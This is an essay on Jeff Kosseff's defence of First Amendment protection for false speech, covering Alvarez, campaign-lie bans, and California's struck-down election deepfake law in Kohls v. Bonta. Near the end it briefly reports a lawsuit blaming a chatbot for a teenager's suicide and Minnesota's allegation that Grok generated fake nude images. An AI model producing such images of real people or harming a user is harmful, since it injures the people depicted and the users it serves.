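# Jeff Kosseff's "Liar in a Crowded Theater" and the regulation of AI-generated misinformation and deepfakes

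## The book, its author and the American law of false speech

*Liar in a Crowded Theater: Freedom of Speech in a World of Misinformation* is a 2023 book by the American legal scholar Jeff Kosseff. It explains and defends a rule that many Americans find hard to believe, that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects most false statements, including deliberate lies. Kosseff wrote with the 2020 election, the COVID-19 pandemic and the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 in mind. He covers misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims, and disinformation, which is misinformation that people spread to deceive. The same body of law now affects whether states may restrict deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered recordings and images that show real people saying or doing things they did not.

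Kosseff was a reporter for *The Oregonian* before he became a lawyer, and later clerked for two federal judges and practiced at the law firm Covington & Burling, according to his University of Minnesota Law School faculty profile, *Jeff Kosseff*. He was teaching cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy when the book came out in October 2023. In 2026 he moved to the University of Minnesota, where he directs a center for media ethics and law, and published *The Future of Free Speech* with Jacob Mchangama, who runs a think tank of the same name at Vanderbilt University.

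Kosseff mostly advises lawmakers to show restraint. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Freedom of Speech in the Digital Age with Professor Jeff Kosseff* (2023), he said he wrote the book to counter "the automatic urge to regulate our way out of the problem." He rejects the label of absolutist, though. In a passage that the former National Security Agency lawyer Gerstell quotes at length in *Book Review*, Kosseff accepts liability for defamation, fraud and lies to government agents, but writes that the bar "has been and should be extraordinarily high." As a description of existing doctrine, this is mostly right, although the leading Supreme Court case leaves legislatures more room than "extraordinarily high" suggests.

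### The line about the theater

The book's title plays on a line by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). *Falsely Shouting Fire* (2024), a study of the line and its uses, ranks it among the most famous hypotheticals in American constitutional law. Charles Schenck, general secretary of the Socialist Party, had printed leaflets attacking the military draft as unconstitutional, and a federal court in Philadelphia convicted him under the Espionage Act. Holmes, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, upheld the conviction. He conceded that the leaflets would have been lawful in ordinary times, but held that in wartime they created a "clear and present danger" of obstructing recruitment. To show that circumstances matter, he added that free speech would not protect someone "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic."

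Kosseff (2022) pointed out in *America's favorite, flimsy pretext for limiting free speech* that nobody in the case had shouted anything. Schenck's offense was a political argument. The popular version of the line also leaves out two conditions, that Holmes's imagined speaker lies and that a panic follows. Within a year, Holmes had moved toward wider protection for speech. In his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, he set out what later writers called the marketplace of ideas, the theory that open competition among claims is the best test of truth.

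The U.S. Supreme Court replaced his wartime test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence as a means of political reform, after he invited a television reporter to film a rally and spoke there of possible "revengeance" against the government. His sentence was a $1,000 fine and one to ten years in prison. The justices reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only where the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The unsigned opinion never mentions *Schenck* and overruled a different precedent, from 1927, but the new test would probably protect a leaflet against the draft.

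*Brandenburg* took away *Schenck*'s authority for jailing dissenters, but it did not settle what the state may do about falsehood, because it concerns incitement and a lie need not incite anyone. Kosseff allows that the theater hypothetical may have made sense in its original setting, as Gowda reports in *The Not So Free Marketplace of Ideas* (2024). He objects that people now use it as a "placeholder justification," a phrase Gerstell quotes from Kosseff's book, for restricting whatever speech they dislike or think harmful.

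*Free Speech Beyond the Marketplace*, Law & Liberty's review of the book, describes two examples from the pandemic. In March 2020, Waylon Bailey joked on Facebook that his local sheriff's office in Louisiana had orders to shoot people infected by a zombie plague. Deputies arrested him under a terrorism statute. A district court likened the post to a cry of fire, but an appeals court reversed the decision, and a jury later awarded Bailey $205,000. In Wisconsin, a sheriff's office threatened 16-year-old Amyiah Cohoon with a disorderly conduct charge for Instagram posts that said she had COVID-19. Her doctor had thought it likely, though a later test was negative. The office's lawyer compared her to someone screaming "fire" in a crowded movie theater, but the office lost the case. Kosseff agrees with people who use the phrase that free speech has limits, but the comparison cannot show that a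 particular falsehood lies outside those limits. In both cases, it was used instead of proof of a panic, which should have been required.

### Which falsehoods the law punishes

The relevant limits on free speech are a few exceptions, which Justice Anthony Kennedy (2012) listed in *United States v. Alvarez* as incitement, obscenity, defamation, speech integral to crime, fighting words, child pornography, fraud, true threats and speech that presents some grave and imminent threat. The list does not include false statements as such. Several kinds of lie are still punishable, but nearly all the statutes and doctrines that Justice Stephen Breyer surveyed in the same case require something more than falsity.

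| Falsehood | What the law requires beyond falsity |
|---|---|
| Perjury | An oath, and a statement that is material, meaning one that could affect the outcome |
| Lies to federal officials | A matter within the government's jurisdiction, and materiality |
| Fraud | A material misrepresentation on which the victim relied, with actual injury as the result |
| False advertising | A commercial setting, such as a company's claims about its own product, where courts apply a different and less protective standard |
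| Defamation | Harm to another's reputation and, for public officials and public figures, actual malice |
| Hoaxes about crimes, attacks or disasters | Substantial public harm that was directly foreseeable, or a lie very likely to cause it |

The last row covers a situation close to Holmes's theater example. Courts could still punish someone for a false alarm that caused a stampede, without relying on *Schenck*.

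Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; spite is not required. The Supreme Court imposed the requirement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for defamation suits by public officials. An honest speaker who fears an expensive mistake may keep quiet about things that are true, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Defamation law also allows small errors. Law & Liberty recounts that the rapper Eminem won a suit brought by a former schoolmate over a song about childhood bullying because the schoolmate had bullied him, even though the details were inaccurate.

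The suit by Dominion Voting Systems against Fox News shows how much the state-of-mind requirement matters. Dominion, which makes voting machines, sued over broadcasts that accused it of rigging the 2020 election. Before trial the judge ruled that the statements about the company were false. Dominion still had to persuade a jury that the people responsible at Fox knew this or recklessly ignored the truth, and it relied on internal messages in which hosts and executives privately dismissed the claims. Fox settled in April 2023 for about $787 million, so no jury decided whether Fox had the required state of mind. In his Technology Policy Institute interview, Kosseff offered the case as evidence that existing law can make liars pay. It is fair evidence, but few plaintiffs will find internal messages like those.

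Fox had to answer for its own programs, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields social media companies and other online services from most liability for content that others supply. Users remain liable for what they post. Congress could narrow or repeal Section 230, and in 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had also invoked the crowded theater, introduced a bill to lift the shield from health misinformation that platforms' algorithms promote during a public-health emergency. Kosseff answered that such a change would achieve less than its supporters expect, since the First Amendment would still protect much of the misinformation. He is right about falsehoods that no court could punish anyway, but lifting the shield would matter for defamation, because a victim could then try to sue the platform as well as the user.

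### United States v. Alvarez

Each rule in the table ties falsity to some further harm. In *Alvarez* the Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could punish a lie for its falsity alone. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water district board, introduced himself at his first public meeting as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, with up to a year in prison for lies about the Medal of Honor. Alvarez does not seem to have lied to get a job, money or any privilege. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal, and an appeals court found the act invalid.

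The government argued that false statements have no value in themselves, so the Constitution protects them only as far as necessary to avoid chilling true ones. It quoted earlier Supreme Court opinions in support. Kennedy, writing for himself, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, replied that all the quotations came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other legally recognized harm. In those cases the Court had required a knowing or reckless falsehood in order to protect more speech, and the government wanted to use that requirement to justify punishing speech. If it could, Kennedy wrote, officials could list subjects on which lying is a crime, and he saw no principle that would stop the list from growing.

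These four justices formed a plurality, short of a majority of the Court, and applied strict scrutiny, the test for most laws that restrict speech because of its content. Courts presume such a law invalid, and the government must show a compelling interest and prove that the restriction is the least restrictive effective means of serving it. There must also be a direct causal link between the restriction and the injury it is meant to prevent. Kennedy accepted that the government's interest in the Medal's integrity was "beyond question." But the government had no evidence that impostors lower the public's regard for military honors. It also had not shown why counterspeech, which means answering false speech with correction, rebuttal or ridicule, would not be enough. People had mocked Alvarez online, the press had reported his lie, and a fellow board member had called for his resignation. A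 searchable public database of recipients would expose other impostors without restricting anyone's speech.

Few cases could suit counterspeech better. Only 3,476 Medals had ever been awarded, so anyone could check the claim against a list. The liar was a known person speaking at a public meeting, and a delay in correcting the lie would have caused no added harm.

Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that the act was unconstitutional but applied a less strict test, intermediate scrutiny, under which courts consider whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its benefits. He thought that false statements about easily verifiable facts are less valuable than true ones and that the government often has good reason to prohibit them. But he objected to the act's breadth. It covered family conversations and barroom boasts, and a prosecutor could enforce it selectively, for example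 by charging a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero while ignoring members of other political groups who told similar lies. Breyer suggested that a narrower statute might be constitutional if it required proof of specific harm, or at least materiality, or if it covered only the settings in which such lies do the most damage.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas. He read the act as already narrow because it covered only knowing falsehoods about hard facts within the speaker's own knowledge, exempted satire and performance, and favored no political viewpoint. He argued that such lies have no value and that punishing them deters nobody from saying anything worthwhile. This is the best case for the statute, and Breyer's hypothetical pacifist is the best answer to it, because a law that is neutral on its face can still let prosecutors choose their targets.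 Even the dissenters saw broad areas in which penalties for supposedly false speech would endanger the truth. Breyer quoted them on this point and gave philosophy, religion, history and the social sciences as examples.

Six justices voted to strike the act down, but only four of them applied strict scrutiny. Lower courts that face a divided decision usually follow the narrowest opinion supporting the result, here Breyer's. *Alvarez* therefore establishes that a legislature may not punish a lie merely for being a lie, but it leaves open how much more a statute must require. Congress responded by narrowing the law. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Alvarez*, President Obama signed a new Stolen Valor Act a year later, which covers only fraudulent claims made to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

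### Lies in election campaigns

Breyer was more hesitant about politics. He wrote that a false statement in a campaign is more likely to change what people do, since it may win their votes, but that prosecuting the speaker is also more dangerous because it may change the election result. He noted that some lower courts had upheld narrow laws in this area, including a Michigan ban on falsely claiming to be the incumbent, but declined to say whether those courts were right.

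Courts that later reviewed broader bans on false campaign statements were less hesitant, and struck down those in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts. The media-law scholars Chip Stewart and Jeremy Littau describe the rulings in Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* (2024). Each court applied strict scrutiny and accepted that fair elections are a compelling interest, but found that the law was not narrowly tailored. Citing *Alvarez*, the courts held that counterspeech was the less restrictive way to deal with a political lie.

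They also worried that a complaint filed in the last weeks of a campaign, or after early voting had begun, could set off an investigation that nobody could finish before the election. The accusation would do damage even if it was unfounded, and campaigns would learn to file complaints as a tactic. This objection is stronger than the appeal to counterspeech because it does not depend on voters hearing and believing the correction. It applies less well to lies about the date of the election or the location of a polling place, which an official can check in minutes. In 2018, as Gerstell notes, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures."

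A legislature that cannot ban a misleading advertisement may instead require the advertiser to label it. The First Amendment also restricts such compelled speech, which is speech the government forces a person to make, because requiring a speaker to say something changes the message. Courts have been more tolerant of disclosure rules in elections than of bans. The Supreme Court upheld some in *Buckley v. Valeo* and again in *Citizens United*, and on that basis Stewart and Littau expect mandatory labels to be the part of the new state deepfake laws most likely to survive. The precedents are an imperfect fit because they concerned disclosure of who was paying for political speech, a more familiar requirement than a notice that the speech itself is artificial.

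## Why Kosseff would keep most false speech legal, and what he would do instead

American courts protect most false statements, and Kosseff devotes the first part of his book to defending that rule. The bookseller Kinokuniya lists eight chapters in that part: Marketplace, Democracy, Sunlight, Truth, Uncertainty, Opinion, Responsibility and Efficacy. In the second part, Kosseff asks when regulation or liability might be an answer, and in the third, "Empowering Rationality," he offers remedies. Several of his reasons for protecting false speech apply only to honest mistakes, so the case for leaving deliberate liars alone depends heavily on how officials would use the power to punish them.

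### The marketplace of ideas

Kosseff starts with the argument most readers already know, from Holmes's dissent in *Abrams*. The Supreme Court voted 7–2 in that case to uphold convictions under a 1918 amendment to the Espionage Act, which made it a crime to urge cuts in the production of war materials with intent to hinder the war against Germany. Holmes, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis, wrote that society gains more from "free trade in ideas" than from suppression, and that truth is best tested by a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market."

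Kosseff traces this view to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, as Surya Gowda, a student editor at the journal *ProMarket*, explains in her review. Mill, a fallibilist, held that any belief may be wrong, however settled it seems, and must therefore stay open to challenge. A government that bans a claim also stops the argument that could have shown whether the claim was false. This reasoning requires only that open argument correct errors more reliably than officials would, even if truth does not win every time.

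Even that may be too optimistic, and Kosseff grants that people do not have equal access to the marketplace of ideas and that a single truth may not emerge from it. He also cites the free speech scholar Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky, who argues that First Amendment law presupposes a "rational audience." The law professors Genevieve Lakier and Evelyn Douek are harsher, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Schenck v. United States* that people use the market metaphor to justify deregulation while ignoring plenty of evidence of market failure. Kosseff regards the metaphor as incomplete rather than wrong. According to Law & Liberty, he worries that center-left readers will stop supporting free speech if they hear no other defense of it.

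Women, minorities, independent bloggers and small news organizations may struggle to be heard. Kosseff answers that a law against falsehood could silence them first, because they can least afford to defend themselves in court. This is a good reason not to make their position worse, but it does not solve the problem of unequal access, which he concedes.

Kosseff asks audiences to be more rational. Daniel Paul O'Donnell's reading notes on the book, *What a fuss about an omlette!* (2024), describe an extensive discussion of the listener's duty to check doubtful claims, especially in science and journalism. Lakier and Douek defend the theater analogy that Kosseff dislikes, but they support him on this point. They note that someone who hears "fire" in a theater has no time to verify it, while someone who reads a false post about the coronavirus almost always does, and they object to treating social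 media users as automatons. But people who have time to check a claim don't necessarily check it, and no analogy can establish how often they do.

### Fallible officials and changing evidence

Kosseff's next reasons concern who would decide what is false. One comes from the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who argued that citizens cannot govern themselves unless they can investigate and criticize officials without fear of punishment for getting a fact wrong. In a lecture reported in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Free Speech Scholar Defends First Amendment's Broad Speech Protections* (2024), Kosseff said this logic supported *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement criticizing Southern officials for their treatment of Martin Luther King Jr., and the advertisement contained several errors. If those errors had been enough for liability, officials could have used them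 to punish criticism that was largely true.

Facts can also be hard to establish. Kosseff read the depositions from the suit over Eminem's song about his childhood bully, and found that the two men remembered events from some two decades earlier differently. He said on the free speech group FIRE's podcast, *"Liar in a Crowded Theater" with Jeff Kosseff*, that a court in such a case will never have perfect documentation of the truth.

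Scientific evidence changes. In one of the book's cases, a woman's family sued the publisher of *The Last Chance Diet*, alleging that she had died from following the diet. Experts disagreed about whether it was safe, and the court held that the publisher was not liable. Kosseff's larger example is COVID-19, where knowledge of the disease's origin, prevention and treatment shifted. O'Donnell notes a long passage on officials who tried to silence claims that had raised legitimate questions, for instance about a laboratory origin or early advice on masks. Officials who punish people for contradicting current knowledge may therefore punish someone who turns out to be right.

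This argument is persuasive about disputed science but weak on settled facts, such as who received the Medal of Honor or the date of an election, because nobody expects new evidence about them. Uncertainty also doesn't excuse a speaker who knows a claim is false.

### What listeners would lose

Free speech law protects audiences as well as speakers. Kosseff told the Technology Policy Institute that the Supreme Court recognized a right to receive information more than 50 years ago, in a case about Communist mailings. Foreign governments have no First Amendment rights, so Russia could not sue if American officials blocked its propaganda, but an American who wanted to read it might be able to. Kosseff said in 2023 that courts had not fully tested this idea on the internet. He worried less about Russia's interests than about letting the US government alone decide what counts as misinformation.

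Listeners sometimes need to hear a false statement because of who made it. Kosseff discusses two legal privileges that rest on this idea. The fair report privilege protects anyone who accurately reports on a court filing or an official hearing, even if what was said there is false. In the 1970s, a federal appeals court in New York went further and recognized a neutral report privilege for reporting newsworthy accusations by public figures. The court ruled that *The New York Times* could report that the Audubon Society had accused certain scientists of taking payoffs, even though the accusation was untrue.

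Many other courts have rejected the neutral report privilege, including the one that heard Dominion's suit against Fox News. Kosseff thinks Fox would have had a decent chance of using it successfully, since little is more newsworthy than a president's claim that an election was stolen. The argument is sound for a reporter who attributes the claim and leaves viewers to judge it, but weaker for a host who endorses the claim while privately thinking it absurd, as Dominion accused Fox's hosts of doing.

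### The chilling effect and the danger of abuse

Kosseff illustrates the chilling effect with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, and Kosseff explains that liability for such errors would make everyone too afraid of lawsuits to publish. As a reporter, Kosseff himself faced a congressman's threat of a defamation suit to stop one investigation and threats of jail in Texas over another. He says the First Amendment made both threats empty, but they would have been a real concern in Britain.

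But the mushroom publisher had made an honest mistake, so the case supports a rule that protects careless or unlucky speakers, and *Sullivan* already provides one for criticism of officials. The chilling effect is only an indirect reason to protect deliberate liars. If lies were punishable, an honest speaker might have to go through an investigation and a trial to prove that he was honest.

Kosseff defends legal protection for liars by pointing to how future officials could use the power to punish them. He told the Technology Policy Institute that what matters is how "the person who will get those powers years down the road" uses them, not the good intentions of those who weaken free speech. He told FIRE that he had heard supposedly reasonable people propose jail for politicians who falsely claim to have won an election. Goldfeder (2026), in *America's 'Honesty Crisis'*, discusses a similar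 proposal by the lawyer Andrew Weissmann to make election lying a crime and bar the liars from public office. Under such a law, prosecutors who answer to the declared winner could charge the loser for disputing the result.

Kosseff expects each administration to change the official definition of falsehood to suit its interests, which would further reduce public trust. The Louisiana and Wisconsin sheriffs who pursued people over COVID posts show that officials will stretch even existing laws. Michael Conklin, in *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*, cites a British example from Kosseff's later book with Mchangama: some of the first people prosecuted for inciting racial hatred under a 1965 law belonged to the Black Power movement. That law concerned hatred, not falsehood, but it shows how a speech law can be used against people its supporters meant to protect.

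Kosseff does not always apply this reasoning. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which critics called a Ministry of Truth. He blames a "botched rollout" and finds no evidence that the board meant to censor anyone. Law & Liberty considers this too kind to the officials, and Kosseff's own argument supports that criticism, because if intentions do not matter when powers pass to other people, the board's good intentions should not have reassured him.

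His last reason, efficacy, is that punishment would seldom reduce misinformation. Gerstell reports that the first part of the book ends with this claim. The later book adds that support for extremism in France grew during a crackdown on extremist speech. This is weak evidence, because a government is likely to crack down when extremism is already growing.

### Why he rejects case-by-case balancing

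Kosseff accepts the established exceptions, such as perjury and fraud, although officials could abuse the power these give them too. The only serious absolutist he can name is the late Justice Hugo Black. But he does not want courts to ask, each time an unpopular kind of speech appears, whether its harms outweigh its benefits. He calls this an "ad hoc balancing test" and associates it with Europe. Under such a test, he told FIRE, the First Amendment would protect only "the speech that we want it to protect."

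When the law defines an offense, as it does perjury, people know in advance what they must not do, and a judge can require the prosecutor to prove specific things. If a judge instead weighs the speech's harm against its value, with no fixed list of things to prove, speakers learn only after speaking whether their speech was legal, and the result may depend on how much the judge values it.

Existing law does not fit this contrast neatly, because Breyer's test in *Alvarez* is also a form of balancing, though it weighs a whole statute rather than one person's remark. Kosseff can still object to creating new exceptions whenever speech seems harmful, but he cannot say that American courts never weigh the value of false speech when they review a law.

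### Speaking without coercing

Kosseff's first proposal is for officials to say publicly that a claim is wrong and explain why, leaving people free to disbelieve them. He does not want officials to press social media companies to remove the claim, a kind of pressure lawyers call jawboning. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had pressed book distributors to stop selling titles it considered indecent.

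Officials can pressure a platform more easily than the user who wrote a post, because the platform loses little by deleting the post and could face costly regulation if it refuses. Kosseff was uncomfortable with the FBI's routine contacts with platforms, and with politicians who criticized health misinformation while threatening to revoke Section 230. He regards such criticism, combined with the threat to revoke Section 230, as an implicit threat even if nobody explicitly links the two.

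Kosseff hoped the Supreme Court would draw a clear line between persuasion and coercion in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about the Biden administration's contacts with platforms. In June 2024 the Court instead ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an actual or imminent injury from the conduct they challenged. It had reaffirmed the ban on coercion a month earlier in *NRA v. Vullo*, but officials still have little guidance on where that line falls. Kosseff's suggestion that Congress define forbidden jawboning by statute therefore remains useful.

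### Reducing the demand for falsehood

Most of his other remedies are meant to make people less willing to believe lies. He asks officials to speak with "candor, transparency, and humility," and says that during the pandemic they should have been open about what they did not know. He also wants platforms to disclose how they moderate content. He doubts that disclosure would improve their decisions, but thinks it might build trust.

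Kosseff's model for schools is Finland, where children learn in kindergarten to tell fairy tales from reality, and later study primary sources and how to verify a social media post. He would add civics teaching, support for libraries, and public and nonprofit money for local news. He admits that some independent outlets spread a lot of misinformation, but argues that journalists at least belong to a profession that tries to report the truth.

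Gowda doubts that the United States can carry this out. Distrust of government may have less to do with poor public health messages than with inequality, failed foreign policy and congressional gridlock, which candor would not fix. State politics shapes what schools teach. Subsidies may not save local newspapers from the economic trends destroying them. She concludes that the marketplace of ideas is already broken and led to the present misinformation crisis.

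Kosseff told his Cornell audience that no solution is perfect, and he argues that regulation would bring its own dangers without curing the underlying problem. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that penalties would work better. It does not answer Gowda's practical doubts, because Kosseff's remedies are an alternative to regulation only if people can carry them out.

Kosseff does not trust officials with the power to punish falsehood, yet his plan would give them influence over school curricula and newspaper budgets. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to dismantle Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, for alleged ideological nonconformity. A local newspaper that depended on public grants could face similar pressure unless the law kept politicians from controlling the grants.

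Relying on existing liability is the only part of Kosseff's program that needs no new institutions. He would prosecute people who break the law even if someone else's lies motivated them, as many of the January 6 rioters claimed. Gerstell doubts this would change much, and it does leave the original liar unpunished.

Defamation law lets victims sue the liar, and Kosseff admires how Dominion prepared its case against Fox. Before suing, the company repeatedly published corrections with evidence, which answered the accusations in public and later helped show that Dominion had warned Fox. But Kosseff does not expect defamation law to solve misinformation in general. Dominion was an identifiable victim with a great deal of money at stake, whereas a lie about vaccines or voting often harms society as a whole and gives no individual a claim. An ordinary person defamed by an internet troll may have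 a claim but be unable to pay for the suit.

### The charge of false equivalence

In *The Future of Free Speech*, Mchangama and Kosseff (2026) extend the argument worldwide, describing a "free speech recession" in both democracies and autocracies. The political scientist Thomas Keck, who admires both authors' earlier work, objects that they treat unlike cases as equivalent. They criticize Germany's 2017 internet law and suggest that Russia, Turkey and other authoritarian states copied it, but Keck finds no real evidence that they did. He also faults them for writing that President Trump's second term "started promisingly" with an executive order on free speech. Keck notes that Trump signed another order the same day, authorizing action against immigrants who support protests the administration dislikes.

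Conklin, a much friendlier reviewer, has doubts about whether free speech is in recession. One country may forbid attacks on its rulers while a slightly larger one forbids attacks on a faith, and he sees no objective way to tell which ban restricts speech more.

The book partly answers Keck by acknowledging "clear differences" between democracies and autocracies and giving autocracies their own chapter. But Keck's complaint is about how much those differences matter. He argues that the European Court of Human Rights defers to speech restrictions in stable democracies such as France and Germany, but not to similar ones in Turkey or Russia. If he is right, an independent court can sometimes prevent people who would abuse a power to restrict speech from inheriting it unchanged. That weakens Kosseff's best argument for protecting liars, though a ruling against an autocrat helps only if the autocrat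 obeys it.

Keck also asks why the world's most protective free speech law has not prevented the current wave of American censorship, and whether that law is partly responsible. Kosseff could reply that officials who punish critics are violating the First Amendment, and that courts need a strong rule to stop them. Keck partly agrees, since he cites work by Lakier on how the ban on jawboning can restrain Trump. But this reply does not address the possibility, which Keck raises but does not prove, that protected lies helped bring such officials to power. Kosseff tells people who fear authoritarianism that weakening free speech would only help an authoritarian. That may well be true, but it does not follow that strong protection for lies will keep one out of office.

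## How the argument applies to AI-generated speech and election deepfake laws

Kosseff expects the First Amendment to cover much of what people make with AI, but he thinks courts have yet to decide whose right it is. In a late July 2026 interview, MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, he named three possible holders of the right, namely the company that built the system, the person who prompts it and the person who receives the result. He guessed that courts would protect some combination of them and that clear guidance would take quite a few years.

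If only the prompter has a right, it is unclear who could object when a state restricts an answer the prompter never foresaw. The right to receive information, which Kosseff has also invoked for Americans who want to read Russian propaganda, avoids that problem because it does not require a speaker with rights. Character Technologies relied on this right when it was sued by a mother who blamed its chatbot for her son's suicide. It also compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which courts have protected. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, the court was not persuaded that the company had adequately explained its position on the chatbot's output. That was an early ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it left the question open.

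If AI output never counted as speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor without having to justify the ban. Kosseff instead judges laws on AI by the content they restrict, and regards political images as far better protected than fake nude images of real people. On that view, a defamatory paragraph is just as defamatory whether a person or a machine wrote it.

*The Future of Free Speech*, Kosseff's 2026 book with Mchangama, has a chapter on artificial intelligence in its part on the free speech recession. *New book calls for a global recommitment to free speech*, an announcement from their think tank, also called The Future of Free Speech, describes AI as a "dual threat". Authoritarian governments can use it for surveillance and censorship, while governments and companies in democracies can restrict in advance what it may produce. Mchangama and Kosseff also warn that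 combining AI with neurotechnology "brings us closer to a dystopian reality." Conklin finds this alarmist and compares it to old fears about the printing press and photography. The charge is awkward for Mchangama and Kosseff because they accuse others of much the same thing. In *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"* (2026), they argue that European leaders' warnings of a democratic apocalypse in 2024 did not come true.

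### California's ban and the Harris parody

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political humor as "Mr. Reagan," published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI-generated imitation of her voice described her as a diversity hire. Elon Musk shared the video, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded that such manipulation should be illegal. In September Newsom signed AB 2839, and Kohls sued.

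AB 2839 applied to digitally created or altered audio, images and video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. In the 120 days before an election, nobody could distribute such material if it showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not, and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines likely to undermine confidence in the result, and for some of these the ban lasted until 60 days after the election. Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried a label.

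The ban required malice, in much the same sense as defamation law does. That requirement does not protect parodists, because they always know that the video is fake.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024 and held it unconstitutional on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. By then, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined the case. Both sides agreed that at least strict scrutiny applied, so the Supreme Court justices' disagreement in *Alvarez* over the right test made no difference.

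Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject. A fake video that made Harris look foolish was illegal if it was likely to cost her votes, but an equally deceptive one that made her look heroic was not. The law also treated speakers differently, since candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves, while broadcasters and websites were exempt from damages.

California tried to fit the ban within the established exceptions for defamation and fraud. But AB 2839 required only that harm to a reputation or to "electoral prospects" be reasonably likely, and it did not require reliance and injury, as fraud does. A voter who believed the Harris video might have thought less of her, but the state did not have to show that anyone had believed it or acted on it. California answered that lies intended to manipulate voters cause a harm the law can recognize. Mendez replied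 that under *Alvarez* an intent to deceive is not enough.

Mendez thought the law departed most from those exceptions in whom it allowed to sue. Anyone who received a prohibited video could seek damages and attorney's fees, even from someone who had only reposted it. Harris's supporters could have sued Kohls whether or not she objected to the video. Mendez wrote that almost anyone could act as a "censorship czar." Courts that struck down older bans on campaign lies had worried about the same danger, but AB 2839 made it worse because a partisan could sue without first persuading an official to act.

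### Why the law failed strict scrutiny

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state had submitted evidence that deepfakes can influence how people vote, discourage them from voting and reduce their trust in the result. The law failed because California had not used the least restrictive means of protecting elections.

Existing law offered candidates some remedies, including suits for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. Mendez also described narrower laws that California could have written. It could have punished false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them, or limited the ban to demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also have let only harmed candidates sue, or answered the deepfakes instead of banning them, for example by paying for public education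 about AI.

The state's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract. An expert for the plaintiffs pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok. He called them scalable solutions that people were already adopting. Mendez found that California had provided no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail. Adoption doesn't prove that corrections reach voters in time, but the state had the burden of proof. Grok has since become an awkward example because its maker is in court over fake nude images that Minnesota alleges Grok generated.

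According to Ashley Belanger, who interviewed him for Ars Technica, Kosseff thought Mendez was "exactly right" in 2024 to call more speech the best remedy for election deepfakes. Kosseff called the law "a clear violation of the First Amendment" and said the opinion recognized that regulation is not an appropriate solution to any problem deepfakes might cause. The latter claim overstates the ruling, because Mendez rejected one broad law and suggested several narrower ones. In the same interview, Kosseff allowed that some narrower rules might be possible.

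### Labels and vague standards

To qualify for AB 2839's parody exemption, Kohls had to state that his video had been manipulated, using a label of a prescribed size that would have filled the whole screen in many videos. California compared the label to campaign finance disclosures and asked for a more lenient test. Mendez wrote that a mandatory label "would kill the joke." He refused to apply the more lenient test because satire is creative expression and the state was telling the satirist what to put in it.

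Kosseff agreed that this kind of compelled speech changes the character of parody. In 2024 Mendez thought a spoken disclaimer for audio might not be unduly burdensome, while Kosseff suspected that even this could alter the satire. By 2025 the state was arguing that the court could save the parody exemption by removing only the rule on label size. Mendez answered that California would then require labels on jokes but not on videos seriously meant to deceive. He did not decide whether a state could require a modest label on all deceptive election content. The objection that a label spoils the joke has little force when the label is on a serious forgery.

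He also held the law unconstitutionally vague. Whether a video harms a candidate's prospects can depend on who watches it. A fake in which a candidate calls for open borders might please some of her supporters but drive other voters away. California could not apply the standard consistently to the Harris parody, so Kohls could hardly have known in advance whether he was breaking the law. The state first told the court that a voter could have taken the video for real, then argued that parody does not purport to be authentic and so fell outside the ban. At oral argument, its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the video.

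Mendez's order stops California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. It does not protect anyone else, although other defendants could cite his reasoning.

A companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez also ruled against it in August 2025, but because Section 230, a federal law, preempted it, he did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. This defeat is less permanent than the one over AB 2839 because Congress can amend Section 230 by statute, but not the First Amendment.

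### Lies about how to vote

Kosseff told Belanger that the Supreme Court has suggested states could perhaps regulate deepfakes that mislead people about the mechanics of voting. Mendez cited similar reasoning by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who thinks lies about election procedures are easier to regulate than lies about candidates. A law against misstating polling hours also gives a prosecutor little room to favor one party.

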